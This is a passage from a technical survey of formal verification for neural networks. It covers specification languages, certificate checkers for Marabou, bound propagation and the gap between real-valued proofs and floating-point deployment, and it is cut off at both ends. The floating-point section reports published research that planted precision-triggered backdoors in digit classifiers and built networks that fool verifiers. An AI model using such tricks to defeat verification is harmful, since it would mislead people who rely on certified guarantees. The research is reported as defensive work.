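  (forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1) => f x ! 0 <= 1
```

The exclamation mark selects an entry, and `Rat` is the type of rational numbers. The file declares the network's type but contains no weights. Vehicle is dependently typed, so its type checker finds mismatched tensor sizes before any verifier starts. Because $f$ is continuous and every real input has rational inputs arbitrarily close to it, a bound of 1 that holds at every rational input also holds at every real input.

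In Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison, the specification is much shorter than its equivalent in VNN-LIB, the standard query language for neural network verifiers. VNN-LIB has no variables for whole tensors, and the one-line statement that an image classifier tolerates small disturbances takes a couple of thousand lines in it. The user must also negate the claim by hand, because a VNN-LIB query can only check whether a counterexample exists. CAISAR, a similar platform, works with many more verifiers than Vehicle and can use several together, but its language has no dependent types, so it cannot put input sizes into types.

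Vehicle is meant for proofs about a larger program that contains a network. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, divides such a proof into three lemmas. Let $e$ convert real-world quantities into the network's inputs, let $u$ convert its outputs back, and let $s$ be the surrounding program. The lemmas are

$$\Xi(f), \qquad \forall g.\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \qquad \forall h.\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h)).$$

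In her example, a neural network controls the acceleration of a car that is following another car. $\Psi$ is the safety property of the whole system, that the gap between the cars stays above zero. $\Phi$ is the requirement, in physical units, that the controller brake with at least strength $B$ if the gap is larger than $v^2/2B$, where $v$ is the relative speed. $\Xi$ is the same requirement rescaled to numbers between −1 and 1, the range the network was trained on.

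A verifier such as Marabou searches for a proof of $\Xi(f)$, which involves thousands of weights but no differential equations. A proof assistant handles the claim about $\Psi$, which concerns the cars' motion and doesn't involve the weights. Vehicle expresses the rescaling step and compiles the specification for both tools. It can also turn the specification into a training objective, so that training pushes the network towards satisfying the property the verifier will later check.

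The lemmas about $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold for every function with the stated property, so the proof assistant never needs a definition of the trained network. This avoids most of the representation problems above and makes the choice of foundation less important for the network than for the surrounding system. Komendantskaya reported that Vehicle could connect only to the verifier Marabou and the proof assistant Agda. She wanted it to support provers with better libraries for the mathematics of the surrounding system, such as KeYmaera X for differential equations and Rocq for probability.

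The division also adds to the trusted base. If Agda takes $\Xi(f)$ from Marabou without checking it, an error in Marabou can make the final safety theorem false even though Agda has checked every other step.

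## How is a claim about one trained network checked?

An error in Marabou would do less harm if Marabou output a certificate with each answer that a simpler program could check. Most formal work on trained networks uses a fast solver to search for the proof and a checker to replay the solver's certificate. A proof assistant could do the search too, but there may be exponentially many cases, and a tactic works through them far more slowly than optimised C++ or a program on a graphics processor. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, consider verifying the solver itself close to infeasible for a tool as large as Marabou.

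If the property is false, the certificate is a counterexample. A solver can refute the claim $f \le 0.9$ by outputting the input $(1, 0)$, and anyone can check that $f(1, 0) = 1$. A certificate for a true property has to show that none of infinitely many inputs is a counterexample.

### Bounding the output

Bound propagation computes ranges for a network's outputs by pushing ranges of inputs through its layers. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. To get the upper bound of a linear step, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight:

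$$\overline{u}_i = b_i + \sum_{W_{ij} > 0} W_{ij}\,\overline{x}_j + \sum_{W_{ij} < 0} W_{ij}\,\underline{x}_j .$$

The lower bound swaps the two. For a ReLU unit, the method applies ReLU to both ends of the range.

This is the interval reading of TorchLean's graph, which gave only $f \le 2$ on the running example. For the output to be 2, both ReLU units would have to output 1, but $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ cannot both equal 1. The interval bound is loose because intervals don't record that the two units depend on the same difference.

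CROWN, a family of methods that many current verifiers use, keeps some of that information by bounding each value with a linear expression in the inputs. Suppose a ReLU unit's input $t$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. Then

$$\alpha t \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(t) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(t - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. In the running example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both units, so the line is $(t + 1)/2$. Adding the two upper bounds gives

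$$f(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} \;=\; 1 .$$

The inputs cancel, and the claim follows without splitting into cases.

For lower bounds, the verifier can choose the slope $\alpha$ of each unit, which affects how tight the bound is. Equal slopes prove $f \ge 0$, because the inputs cancel again. Slopes of 1 and 0 give $f \ge x_1 - x_2$, which proves only $f \ge -1$. The variant $\alpha$-CROWN searches for good slopes by numerical optimisation. A checker doesn't have to verify the optimisation, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound.

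TorchLean contains both kinds of bound propagation. The soundness argument, like the one for backpropagation, combines one lemma per operation. Each lemma states that if the operation's inputs lie within their bounds, its output lies within the bounds computed for it.

CROWN does unusually well on the running example. The upper line is already half a unit too high at $t = 0$, and in a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

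### Farkas' lemma and proof trees

Splitting the running example on whether $x_1 \ge x_2$ leaves only linear inequalities. In the case $x_1 \ge x_2$, adding $x_1 \le 1$ to $-x_2 \le 0$ gives $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$, which contradicts $x_1 - x_2 > 1$. A solver that finds this argument only needs to output how many times to use each inequality, here once each, and these multipliers are the certificate.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. Desmartin and colleagues state it for equations $p_i(x) = 0$ and inequalities $q_j(x) \ge 0$, where every $p_i$ and $q_j$ is linear. Such a system has no solution exactly when there are numbers $c_i$ and non-negative numbers $d_j$ for which

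$$\sum_i c_i\,p_i(x) + \sum_j d_j\,q_j(x)$$

is a negative constant.

One direction is easy to prove. At a solution, every $p_i$ is zero and every $q_j$ is at least zero, so the sum can't be negative. The other direction, that multipliers always exist, is harder to prove, but a checker doesn't rely on it. If the solver can't find multipliers, the claim remains unproved.

This version of the lemma has no strict inequalities, so to apply it to the running example we have to replace $f > 1$ with something like $f \ge 1.001$. With all multipliers equal to 1, the sum is

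$$(x_1 - x_2 - 1.001) + (1 - x_1) + x_2 = -0.001 .$$

This proves $f < 1.001$ in the case $x_1 \ge x_2$. A variant of the lemma that allows strict inequalities proves the stronger bound $f \le 1$, because the same sum then yields the contradiction $0 > 0$.

A certificate for a whole network is a tree. Each branching point records a split, usually on whether a ReLU unit is off (its output is zero) or on (its output equals its input). Each leaf contains a list of multipliers showing that the linear constraints in that case have no solution. Here is a tree for the running example, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the outputs of the two units and $y$ is the output of the network:

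```
split on unit 1
├─ off (v1 = 0):           y = v2 ≤ 1
└─ on  (v1 = x1 − x2):     split on unit 2
   ├─ off (v2 = 0):        y = x1 − x2 ≤ 1
   └─ on  (v2 = x2 − x1):  y = 0
```

Every leaf contradicts $y \ge 1.001$. A person would skip the second split, because $x_1 \ge x_2$ already means that unit 2 outputs zero. Marabou can also make such inferences, but they rely on the definition of ReLU as well as linear arithmetic, so Farkas' lemma alone can't justify them. The certificate needs a separate kind of entry for them, which Marabou's developers call a theory lemma.

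### Three ways to run a checker

The most direct way to use a certificate is to expand it into an ordinary proof. Mathlib's `linarith` tactic, which can finish both cases of the running example in Lean, does this by searching for Farkas multipliers with untrusted code, then constructing a proof that the combined inequality is false. This works well for a handful of inequalities, but a tree with thousands of leaves, each combining hundreds of constraints, would expand into an enormous proof.

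Proof by reflection avoids the expansion. The user writes the checker as a function in the proof assistant's own language and proves once that it is sound:

$$\forall G, C.\quad \mathrm{check}(G, C) = \mathrm{true} \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi([\![G]\!]) .$$

Here $G$ is a network, $C$ a certificate and $\Phi$ the property. To apply the theorem to a particular network, the user only has to show that $\mathrm{check}(G, C)$ equals "true".

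In Lean and Rocq, that equation can hold by definition. The kernel evaluates the left side, gets "true" and accepts the proof. The stored proof contains the network and the certificate, but not the steps of the calculation. Definitional equality is therefore an advantage here, although it causes a lot of trouble with the lengths of vectors. The checker has to use rational numbers because the kernel can't evaluate Mathlib's real numbers. Every finite floating-point weight is exactly a fraction, and the soundness theorem can still be about the reals.

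Higher-order logic has no built-in evaluation of this kind. Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 have to derive $\mathrm{check}(G, C) = \mathrm{true}$ by rewriting, and every rewriting step requires at least one kernel inference. Multiplying two long fractions takes many such inferences. HOL users can still check large calculations this way, as they did for the many linear programs in the Kepler proof, but they have to write specialised arithmetic procedures to make it fast enough.

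The third way is to compile the checker and run it as an ordinary program. This is much faster in every system, and the systems differ mainly in what the user then has to trust.

| System | Checking inside the kernel | Compiled checking | What compilation adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | The kernel evaluates the checker, with a fast library for large whole numbers | `native_decide` runs compiled code and takes the result as an axiom | Lean's compiler and runtime, plus any foreign code the checker calls |
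| Rocq | The kernel evaluates the checker, optionally on its virtual machine | `native_compute` compiles through OCaml; extraction produces a separate OCaml program | The OCaml compiler, and for extraction also the translation to OCaml |
| Isabelle/HOL | Rewriting, one inference at a time | The `eval` method translates the checker to ML and runs it | The code generator and its settings; the kernel already relies on the ML compiler |
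| HOL4 with CakeML | Rewriting, one inference at a time | CakeML, a compiler verified in HOL4, produces machine code | The formal models of the processor and of input and output |

The first column also involves trusted code. Lean's kernel relies on its number library being correct, and Rocq's kernel relies on its virtual machine being correct.

Lean and Isabelle both record when a proof relies on compiled code for checking. Lean lists the axiom that permits this when it prints what a theorem depends on, and Isabelle marks the theorem as depending on an oracle, a source of theorems outside the kernel. A program extracted from Rocq runs outside Rocq, so its answer has to be assumed in any later Rocq proof that uses it.

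CakeML comes closest to offering compiled speed without trusting a compiler. Its users prove in HOL4 that the machine code computes the same result as the checker they wrote in logic. The resulting theorem is that if the program prints a success message, the claim in its input file is true. HOL4 never derives the claim about the particular network, so anyone continuing the proof there has to add that claim as an assumption. Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, addresses the slowness of HOL more directly by adding a rule for fast evaluation to the kernel, which its developers proved sound.

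### A verified checker for Marabou

Desmartin and colleagues used Imandra, the ACL2-like prover for a subset of OCaml, to verify a checker for Marabou's certificates. Isac and others had written an earlier checker for the same certificates in C++, but nobody had proved it correct. Users can run the new checker and prove theorems about the same code.

The checker receives a query containing linear equations, lower and upper bounds for every variable, and a list of ReLU constraints. For each ReLU unit with input $t$ and output $v$, the query has an extra variable $a = v - t$. Turning the unit off sets the upper bounds of $v$ and $t$ to zero, and turning it on sets $a$ and the lower bound of $t$ to zero. A split therefore changes only bounds, which keeps the checker simple. At each branching point, the checker confirms that the split belongs to a ReLU constraint in the query or divides the range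 of a single variable in two. At each leaf, it forms the linear combination and confirms that the result is a negative constant.

The main theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, no assignment of numbers satisfies the query. The proof is by induction on the tree. The easy direction of Farkas' lemma covers the leaves. For branching points, the team proved that the two halves of a split together cover every solution, so any solution to the original query would have to lie in one of them. The proof of the Farkas part, with its supporting lemmas, is nearly 200 lines long.

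The theorem takes the query as given. If Marabou translated the network into the wrong equations, or gave a hidden unit too narrow an initial range, the checker could accept a certificate that proves nothing about the network. The team plans to connect the result to a specification language such as Vehicle, which would handle the translation.

The checker does all its arithmetic exactly. Marabou computes with floating-point numbers, so its multipliers can be slightly off, and a combination that should cancel may leave a small remainder. The checker then rejects the leaf and can report which one failed. A rounding error can therefore leave a claim without an accepted proof, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid certificate.

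The team tested the checker on two small networks, one with 137 ReLU units for predicting collisions between vehicles and one with 32 for steering a robot. They used 276 certificates from the first and 180 from the second, all smaller than 5 megabytes. Both checkers accepted all of them. The average times per query, in seconds, were:

| | Collision network | Robot network |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 | 5.62 |
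| C++ checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 | 26.72 |

Desmartin and colleagues summarise this as a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times, comparing the Imandra checker's running time with the time Marabou takes to solve the query. That is the relevant figure for deciding whether to check every result. The Imandra checker is roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the collision network and 900 times slower on the robot network.

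The team attributes the difference mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. The rows of a network's equations consist mostly of zeros, and a list stores every one. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier prototype, not yet proved sound, that could also store vectors as search trees that leave out the zeros. The tree version ran faster but was harder to verify. The list version, after extraction to ordinary OCaml, was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark. The prototype and the later checker were tested on different networks, so the ratios don't show whether the checker became slower.

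For the later tests, the team switched off Marabou's theory lemmas. The Imandra code can check them, but the soundness proof doesn't cover them yet. This is a serious restriction because the lemmas let Marabou handle larger networks without splitting on so many units. The code also can't check results for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because Marabou doesn't produce certificates for the approximations it uses on them.

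The soundness proof required very little from the logic. The theorem involves lists of numbers, linear arithmetic and induction on trees, and the team proved it in a system with neither dependent types nor a large mathematical library. They stated Farkas' lemma for polynomials because existing proofs in Rocq's Mathematical Components depend on that library's matrices. They think the work could be repeated in Isabelle/HOL, ACL2, Lean, PVS or Rocq, and describe their preference for Imandra's automation as anecdotal. A version in Lean or Rocq would have the advantage of being checked by a small kernel, whereas users of ACL2-style provers generally trust the whole prover.

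### Robustness results in TorchLean

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 properties of fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The properties are in the format of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. A typical property in this competition is that small changes to an image never change the network's answer.

| Method | Properties proved | Time (seconds) |
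|---|---|---|
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 |
| CROWN, in Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 |
| CROWN with chosen slopes, in Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 |
| Outside $\alpha$-CROWN, on a CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 |
| Outside $\alpha$-CROWN, on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 |

Intervals fail here, as the running example suggested they would. The outside producer finds tighter bounds with a fuller optimiser, which George and colleagues are still reimplementing in Lean. Its 13 results are only candidates, because George and colleagues count a result as a TorchLean result only after Lean has replayed the exported bounds. The other 17 properties may be false, or the bounds may be too loose to prove them.

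Lean's kernel never checked the calculation behind the results in the Lean rows, which George and colleagues describe as "Lean-verified". For speed, the Lean program replayed the bounds with Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, and the kernel has no definition of these numbers that it could evaluate. A "safe" result means that a compiled program ran and found the computed bounds good enough.

Each of the six properties still needs two steps before it is a theorem in Lean. The first is a proof that the computed bounds contain the true ones, because rounding could in principle turn a true upper bound of 1.0000001 into 0.9999999. The second is a way to turn the program's output into a proof, which in Lean would require kernel evaluation or an axiom like the one `native_decide` adds. Replaying the bounds with fractions inside the kernel would supply both steps but take much longer. Even then,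 the theorem would be about the graph Lean reads. A Python script converts the original ONNX network and its property into a file for Lean, and an error in that conversion could make the graph differ from the original.

Their other robustness test is on a smaller problem, a linear classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits. It has 64 inputs, ten outputs and no ReLU units. The classifier labels 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker certifies 318 of the 360 as robust when every pixel may change by up to 0.02. A linear classifier makes this easy. Let $w_c$ and $w_j$ be the weights for the correct digit and for another digit. Changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can reduce the difference between their scores by at most

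$$\varepsilon \sum_k |w_{c,k} - w_{j,k}| ,$$

so there is no need to split into cases or approximate anything. Checking one image takes 0.032 milliseconds on average.

TorchLean also defines a certificate format for the stronger CROWN methods, including $\beta$-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting. A certificate contains the intervals before each activation, the linear bounds at each node, the slopes $\alpha$ and, after a split, which ReLU units were fixed as on or off. The checker recomputes each step and compares the results. A format for the CROWN family matters because tools of this kind handle the largest networks, and in 2023 Marabou was the only proof-producing network verifier that Desmartin and colleagues knew of.

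### How far checked results lag behind

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the newest competition report, lists 553 networks and 3,618 verification problems. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and around 150,000 inputs. The winning tool, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, which is itself unverified, entered every benchmark. It didn't necessarily solve every problem, but the benchmarks include far larger networks than those used to test a checker, which had 137 and 32 ReLU units.

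The competition also shows why certificates would be useful. A tool that claims a property is false has to submit a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network, but a tool that claims a property is true submits no evidence. It gains 10 points if it is right and loses 150 if it is wrong, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false claim that a property is true only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

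This leaves a lot of room for undetected errors. The developer of SobolBox, one of the entries, describes its claims of safety as "high-confidence but unsound", because the tool estimates the output range from samples. A team had Claude Code write vibecheck, the tool in second place, over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Its ranking suggests it works well. If it produced certificates, its users wouldn't have to judge the quality of its code, since a verified checker applies the same checks to a certificate whether a person or an AI wrote the software that produced it.

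But certificates for large networks would be hard to store and check. A proof tree can double with each additional ReLU unit that the verifier has to split on, and each leaf needs its own multipliers. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues note that such proofs "tend to be extremely large", which limits their use, and work on making them smaller. Smaller certificates would help a checker in any foundation, but most in higher-order logic without compiled code, where every arithmetic step takes several inferences.

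## Does a proof over real numbers hold for a network run in floating point?

A checker that works in exact fractions proves a bound on the network as a function of real numbers. The deployed network rounds after almost every operation, which can change the answer. Let

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}.$$

Over the reals, $g(1) = 1$. Deep-learning software often computes in the 32-bit format of IEEE 754, the main standard for floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. In this format the next number after $2^{24}$ is $2^{24} + 2$, so $2^{24} + 1$ falls halfway between two representable numbers. The usual rule rounds a tie to the number whose 24th significant digit is 0, here $2^{24}$. Subtracting $2^{24}$ then gives $g(1) = 0$. The deployed program would therefore violate the bound $g(1) \ge 0.5$ despite a valid Lean proof of that bound over the reals.

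Much smaller constants have the same effect in shorter formats. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, $256 + 1$ rounds to 256.

The bound on the running example still holds in floating point. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and 1 is representable, so if $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 1, its rounded value is too. The other ReLU unit outputs zero, and adding zero is exact. So $f \le 1$ for all floating-point inputs between 0 and 1. Larger networks add up hundreds of rounded products in each unit, so this argument doesn't cover them.

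### Guarantees that failed in deployed arithmetic

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary trained networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). They targeted MIPVerify, a verifier that turns robustness into an optimisation problem for a commercial solver. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it as robust. They then used the verifier to find the permitted disturbance that brought the network closest to changing its answer, and added tiny random changes to that disturbance.

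They repeated this for five ways PyTorch can compute a convolution, using 32 images from each collection. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The dimmed images were at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so the 82 cases aren't an estimate of how often certified images fail. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports the same kind of violation for unaltered test images.

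CROWN did not certify any of the dimmed digits, because its bounds are looser. Jia and Rinard then built a small network to exploit its rounding errors, and CROWN certified it even though each of the five implementations misclassified some permitted input. They also warn against verifying a slightly larger disturbance to absorb the error, since the extra margin is not guaranteed to be enough.

Even with better arithmetic, a verifier can be right about the real-valued network and still certify a useless program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish bounding the outputs of the real-valued network from bounding those of the deployed one. They planted a backdoor in an MNIST network, controlled by a neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. The result is 1 over the reals and in 64-bit arithmetic, but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where it makes the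 network give wrong answers. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

The order of addition can open a backdoor too. In 32 bits, $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ is 1, although $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0. Szász and colleagues built another network around a longer sum of this kind and ran it in two machine-learning frameworks, PyTorch and Flux. Its accuracy depended on how many images the software processed at once:

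| Images per batch | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

All ten verifier set-ups tested, including several versions of CROWN, detected the backdoor in this network but missed the one triggered by precision. They also missed a backdoor that is triggered only if the software, when summing one very large number and 512 ones, adds the large number before almost all of the ones. None of the tested environments adds in that order, so this failure is so far theoretical. The precision failure is more worrying, because verifying in 64 bits and deploying in 32 is an easy mistake to make.

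These are sabotaged networks, and they don't show that honestly trained ones go wrong this badly. They do show that a theorem about the real-valued network implies nothing about the deployed one until someone bounds the difference. Suppose a proof establishes $N(x) \ge m$ over the reals, and another establishes that the deployed network $\hat N$ differs from $N$ by at most $E$ on the same inputs. Then

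$$\hat N(x) \ge m - E .$$

For $g$ at $x = 1$, $E$ is 1, so a real-valued bound of 0.5 gives only $\hat g(1) \ge -0.5$.

### Two formal models of rounding

Proving a value for $E$ requires a formal definition of floating-point arithmetic. Proof assistants use two such definitions, one convenient for error bounds and the other for describing what a computer stores.

The round-on-reals model treats floating-point numbers as a grid of real numbers. Each operation computes its exact result and then rounds it to the grid with a function $R$. George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026), in *FloatLib*, a floating-point library for Lean, prove the basic error bound

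$$|R(x) - x| \le \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ulp}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{ulp}(x)$ is the spacing of the grid near $x$. Near $2^{24}$ the spacing is 2, so an addition can be off by as much as 1, and in $g(1)$ it is. For 32-bit numbers that aren't extremely close to zero, the error is at most $2^{-24}$ times the size of $x$.

The bit-level model defines a number as a string of bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The leading digit of an ordinary number is always 1, so the format doesn't store it. Some patterns stand for infinity, "not a number" or negative zero. Each operation maps bit strings to a bit string, so its definition can also serve as a program.

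A theorem connects the models. Write $\mathrm{val}(a)$ for the real value of a bit string $a$, and $\oplus$ for bit-level addition. If $a$, $b$ and $a \oplus b$ are all finite, then

$$\mathrm{val}(a \oplus b) = R(\mathrm{val}(a) + \mathrm{val}(b)).$$

The condition on the result is needed because the grid has no largest number. Adding the largest finite 32-bit number to itself gives infinity in the bit-level model, while $R$ returns about $6.8 \times 10^{38}$. FloatLib's `val` assigns zero to infinity, so without the condition the equation would set zero equal to that number.

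In the TorchLean paper, George and colleagues prove such theorems for IEEE32Exec, their bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic, and extend them from single operations to whole expressions. A user can then derive an error bound with real-number algebra and, after proving that no intermediate value overflows, apply it to the bit-level program. The user can prove this with ranges from bound propagation if those ranges account for rounding.

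Even the bit-level model must specify which operations the program performs. Many processors have a fused instruction that computes $ax + b$ and rounds once, instead of rounding the product and then the sum. FloatLib's example uses a format with 16 significant bits and the values $a = 1 + 2^{-9}$, $x = 1 - 2^{-9}$ and $b = -1$. The fused instruction returns $-2^{-18}$, and separate operations return 0.

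### What Rocq, the HOL family and Lean provide

Rocq has the most established floating-point library, Flocq, by Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond. Its theory of rounding covers any base and any rule for spacing the representable numbers, and it includes verified bit-level operations that can be executed. Other tools build on Flocq. VCFloat2, for example, automatically derives rounding-error bounds for expressions and can combine them with proofs about C programs. Rocq can also use the processor's 64-bit floating-point arithmetic when checking proofs. This is much faster than emulation, but it relies on axioms that describe the hardware.

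Higher-order logic has supported this kind of work for decades. John Harrison developed a theory of floating-point arithmetic in HOL Light at Intel in the late 1990s and used it to verify algorithms for division and trigonometric functions. Isabelle's public archive of proofs also contains work on floating-point and interval arithmetic.

Lean was behind until recently because its built-in `Float` types were opaque to the kernel. An example in Lean's manual shows that even proving that $0.0$ and $0.0 + 0.0$ pass the floating-point equality test needed `native_decide`. TorchLean's developers wrote IEEE32Exec because of this limitation.

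In August 2026, Lean 4.33 gave its floating-point types a logical definition. The release notes (Lean, 2026) include a proof that $0.1 + 0.2$ differs from $0.3$ in floating point, which the kernel checks by evaluating both sides. Some operations remain opaque, according to Lean's manual. The developers deliberately left error analysis to separate libraries.

One of these, FloatLib, covers standard binary and decimal formats and user-defined formats. It includes proofs that each of its fast implementations returns the same bits as a simple reference definition. Its binary definitions also agreed with TestFloat, an independent test suite, in more than 102 million evaluations. *FLoPS* (2026) formalizes P3109, a proposed standard for very short formats intended for machine learning.

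TorchLean now takes its arithmetic from FloatLib. Its documentation, by George and colleagues, describes a tactic that reads the Lean code of an operation and proves a bound on its rounding error. It also lists a bound for a transformer block, the repeating unit of most language models. This bound applies once the user has bounded the weights and the exact intermediate values.

Every system has few machine-checked results on numerical methods. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) found 13 among roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Lean's Mathlib, 12 among 1,040 entries in Isabelle's archive, and 19 among 593 released Rocq packages. These counts can't be used to rank the systems, because a package can contain hundreds of theorems. But they suggest that a team verifying a network's rounding errors will have to prove much of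 the supporting theory itself.

### The price of explicit arithmetic

The TorchLean paper reports a timing for one stage of a project that trains a neural controller. The stage searches for states that violate the controller's stability condition and adjusts the network to remove them. With only ten candidate states and one search step, it took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long.

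This figure compares two whole implementations, so it is larger than the slowdown from precise rounding rules alone. PyTorch sends entire arrays to optimised machine code, while IEEE32Exec computes the bits of every operation in Lean. The results also differed, with nine of the ten candidates violating the condition in Python and seven in TorchLean.

FloatLib's measurements suggest that better engineering can recover some of the lost speed. Its verified 32-bit addition takes 138.6 nanoseconds, about six times as long as the 22.9 nanoseconds for Berkeley SoftFloat, an established C library that also emulates floating point in software. Hardware is faster than either. In practice, developers can train with ordinary arithmetic and use the explicit model only for the final check.

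### Why GPU code stays outside the proof

A GPU adds long lists of numbers by splitting them among many processing units and combining the partial sums. The order of the additions can depend on the batch size, the library's choice of algorithm and sometimes on which unit finishes first. The formal model of a sum fixes one order, so the GPU may return a different result from the model's even if each addition follows the standard.

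A proof can allow for every order by using a looser bound. If $\hat s$ is the computed sum of $n$ floating-point numbers, a standard result in numerical analysis is

$$\Big|\hat s - \sum_i x_i\Big| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_i |x_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24},$$

in whatever order the additions happen, as long as nothing overflows. For 512 numbers the fraction is about 0.00003. For $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ the bound is about 4, so a verifier that used it would have to admit that the result could be 0. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a Lean library that derives bounds for matrix multiplication from bounds for sums, though it doesn't yet account for overflow or underflow. In a deep network such bounds accumulate from layer to layer and may become too loose to prove anything useful.

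The bound also assumes that the GPU adds the numbers in the formula and rounds each addition in the standard way. Winograd convolution violates the first assumption because it computes different intermediate quantities. Manufacturers don't always publish how their specialised matrix units round internally, so the second assumption can be hard to check.

TorchLean's assumption that GPU code approximately matches the formal definitions therefore comes with conditions on data layout, rounding and order of summation. The evidence for the assumption comes from tests.

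Fountoulakis and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such tests. They audited the five best entries in a public competition for fast GPU code that factors matrices. The organisers had invited people to use AI agents. All five entries had passed every competition test. On 1,050 further cases from the competition's own generator, the winner failed 155 and each of the others failed at least three. NVIDIA's standard routine passed them all, but it was 107 times slower than the winner on the competition's timed cases. The audit gives more reason for caution about heavily optimised new code than about established libraries.

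### Foundation or library?

Most of the difficulty has little to do with the choice of foundation. Set theory, higher-order logic and dependent type theory can all define a 32-bit number, since it is a finite string of bits, and defining the rounding function requires only the real numbers. A single Lean release replaced opaque floats with defined ones without changing the logic, and FloatLib follows the mathematical approach of Flocq, a Rocq library.

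The foundation matters more for convenience and speed. In FloatLib, the widths of the exponent and fraction are part of a number's type, so Lean rejects expressions that accidentally mix two formats. HOL users can encode the widths as types, as they do for vectors, or pass them as values. Kernel evaluation gives Lean and Rocq the same speed advantage for bit-level operations as for checking certificates.

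Changing the network's arithmetic can help more than changing the foundation. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks, which restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. Software can then compute with whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition unless a sum overflows. A proof in any foundation could describe that computation exactly, but the developer would have to train and deploy a network that still performs well with coarse values.

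## Which foundations can state guarantees about learning, randomness and control?

A quantized network is still one fixed function. Training is harder to describe because it chooses the weights using randomly drawn data, and the developer wants to know how well the trained network will do on new data. In reinforcement learning the environment is random too, and a car's controller has to keep the car safe however long the trip lasts. Stating guarantees about these requires probability, limits and differential equations. Set theory, higher-order logic and dependent type theory can define all of them, so in practice the foundations differ mostly in their libraries.

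### A generalisation bound in full

A network's training error is its average loss on the $n$ examples used to train it. Its test error is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. A generalisation bound limits the gap between the two.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved such a bound for a family of functions $f_i$, one for each member $i$ of an index set. If $i$ stands for a setting of the weights and $f_i(x)$ for the resulting network's loss on example $x$, the largest gap in the family is

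$$\mathrm{UD}_n(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sup_i \Big|\frac1n \sum_{k=1}^n f_i(x_k) - \mathbb{E}[f_i]\Big| .$$

The bound has to cover the largest gap because training uses the sample to select a network. For one network fixed in advance, the two errors are probably close. But out of a million networks, some will do well on the sample by luck, and training tends to select those.

Rademacher complexity measures how much room a family has for such luck. Give each example a random sign $\sigma_k$, either 1 or −1, and see how well the best function in the family matches the signs:

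$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{\sigma} \sup_i \Big|\frac1n \sum_{k=1}^n \sigma_k f_i(x_k)\Big| .$$

$\mathfrak R_n$ is the expected value of this quantity over random samples. Now let $\mu$ be any probability measure on a set $\Omega$ of outcomes, and let $X$ be a measurable function that turns an outcome into an example. Suppose the family is countable and non-empty, and every $f_i$ is measurable with values between $-b$ and $b$, where $b > 0$. Then for every $n$ and every $\varepsilon \ge 0$,

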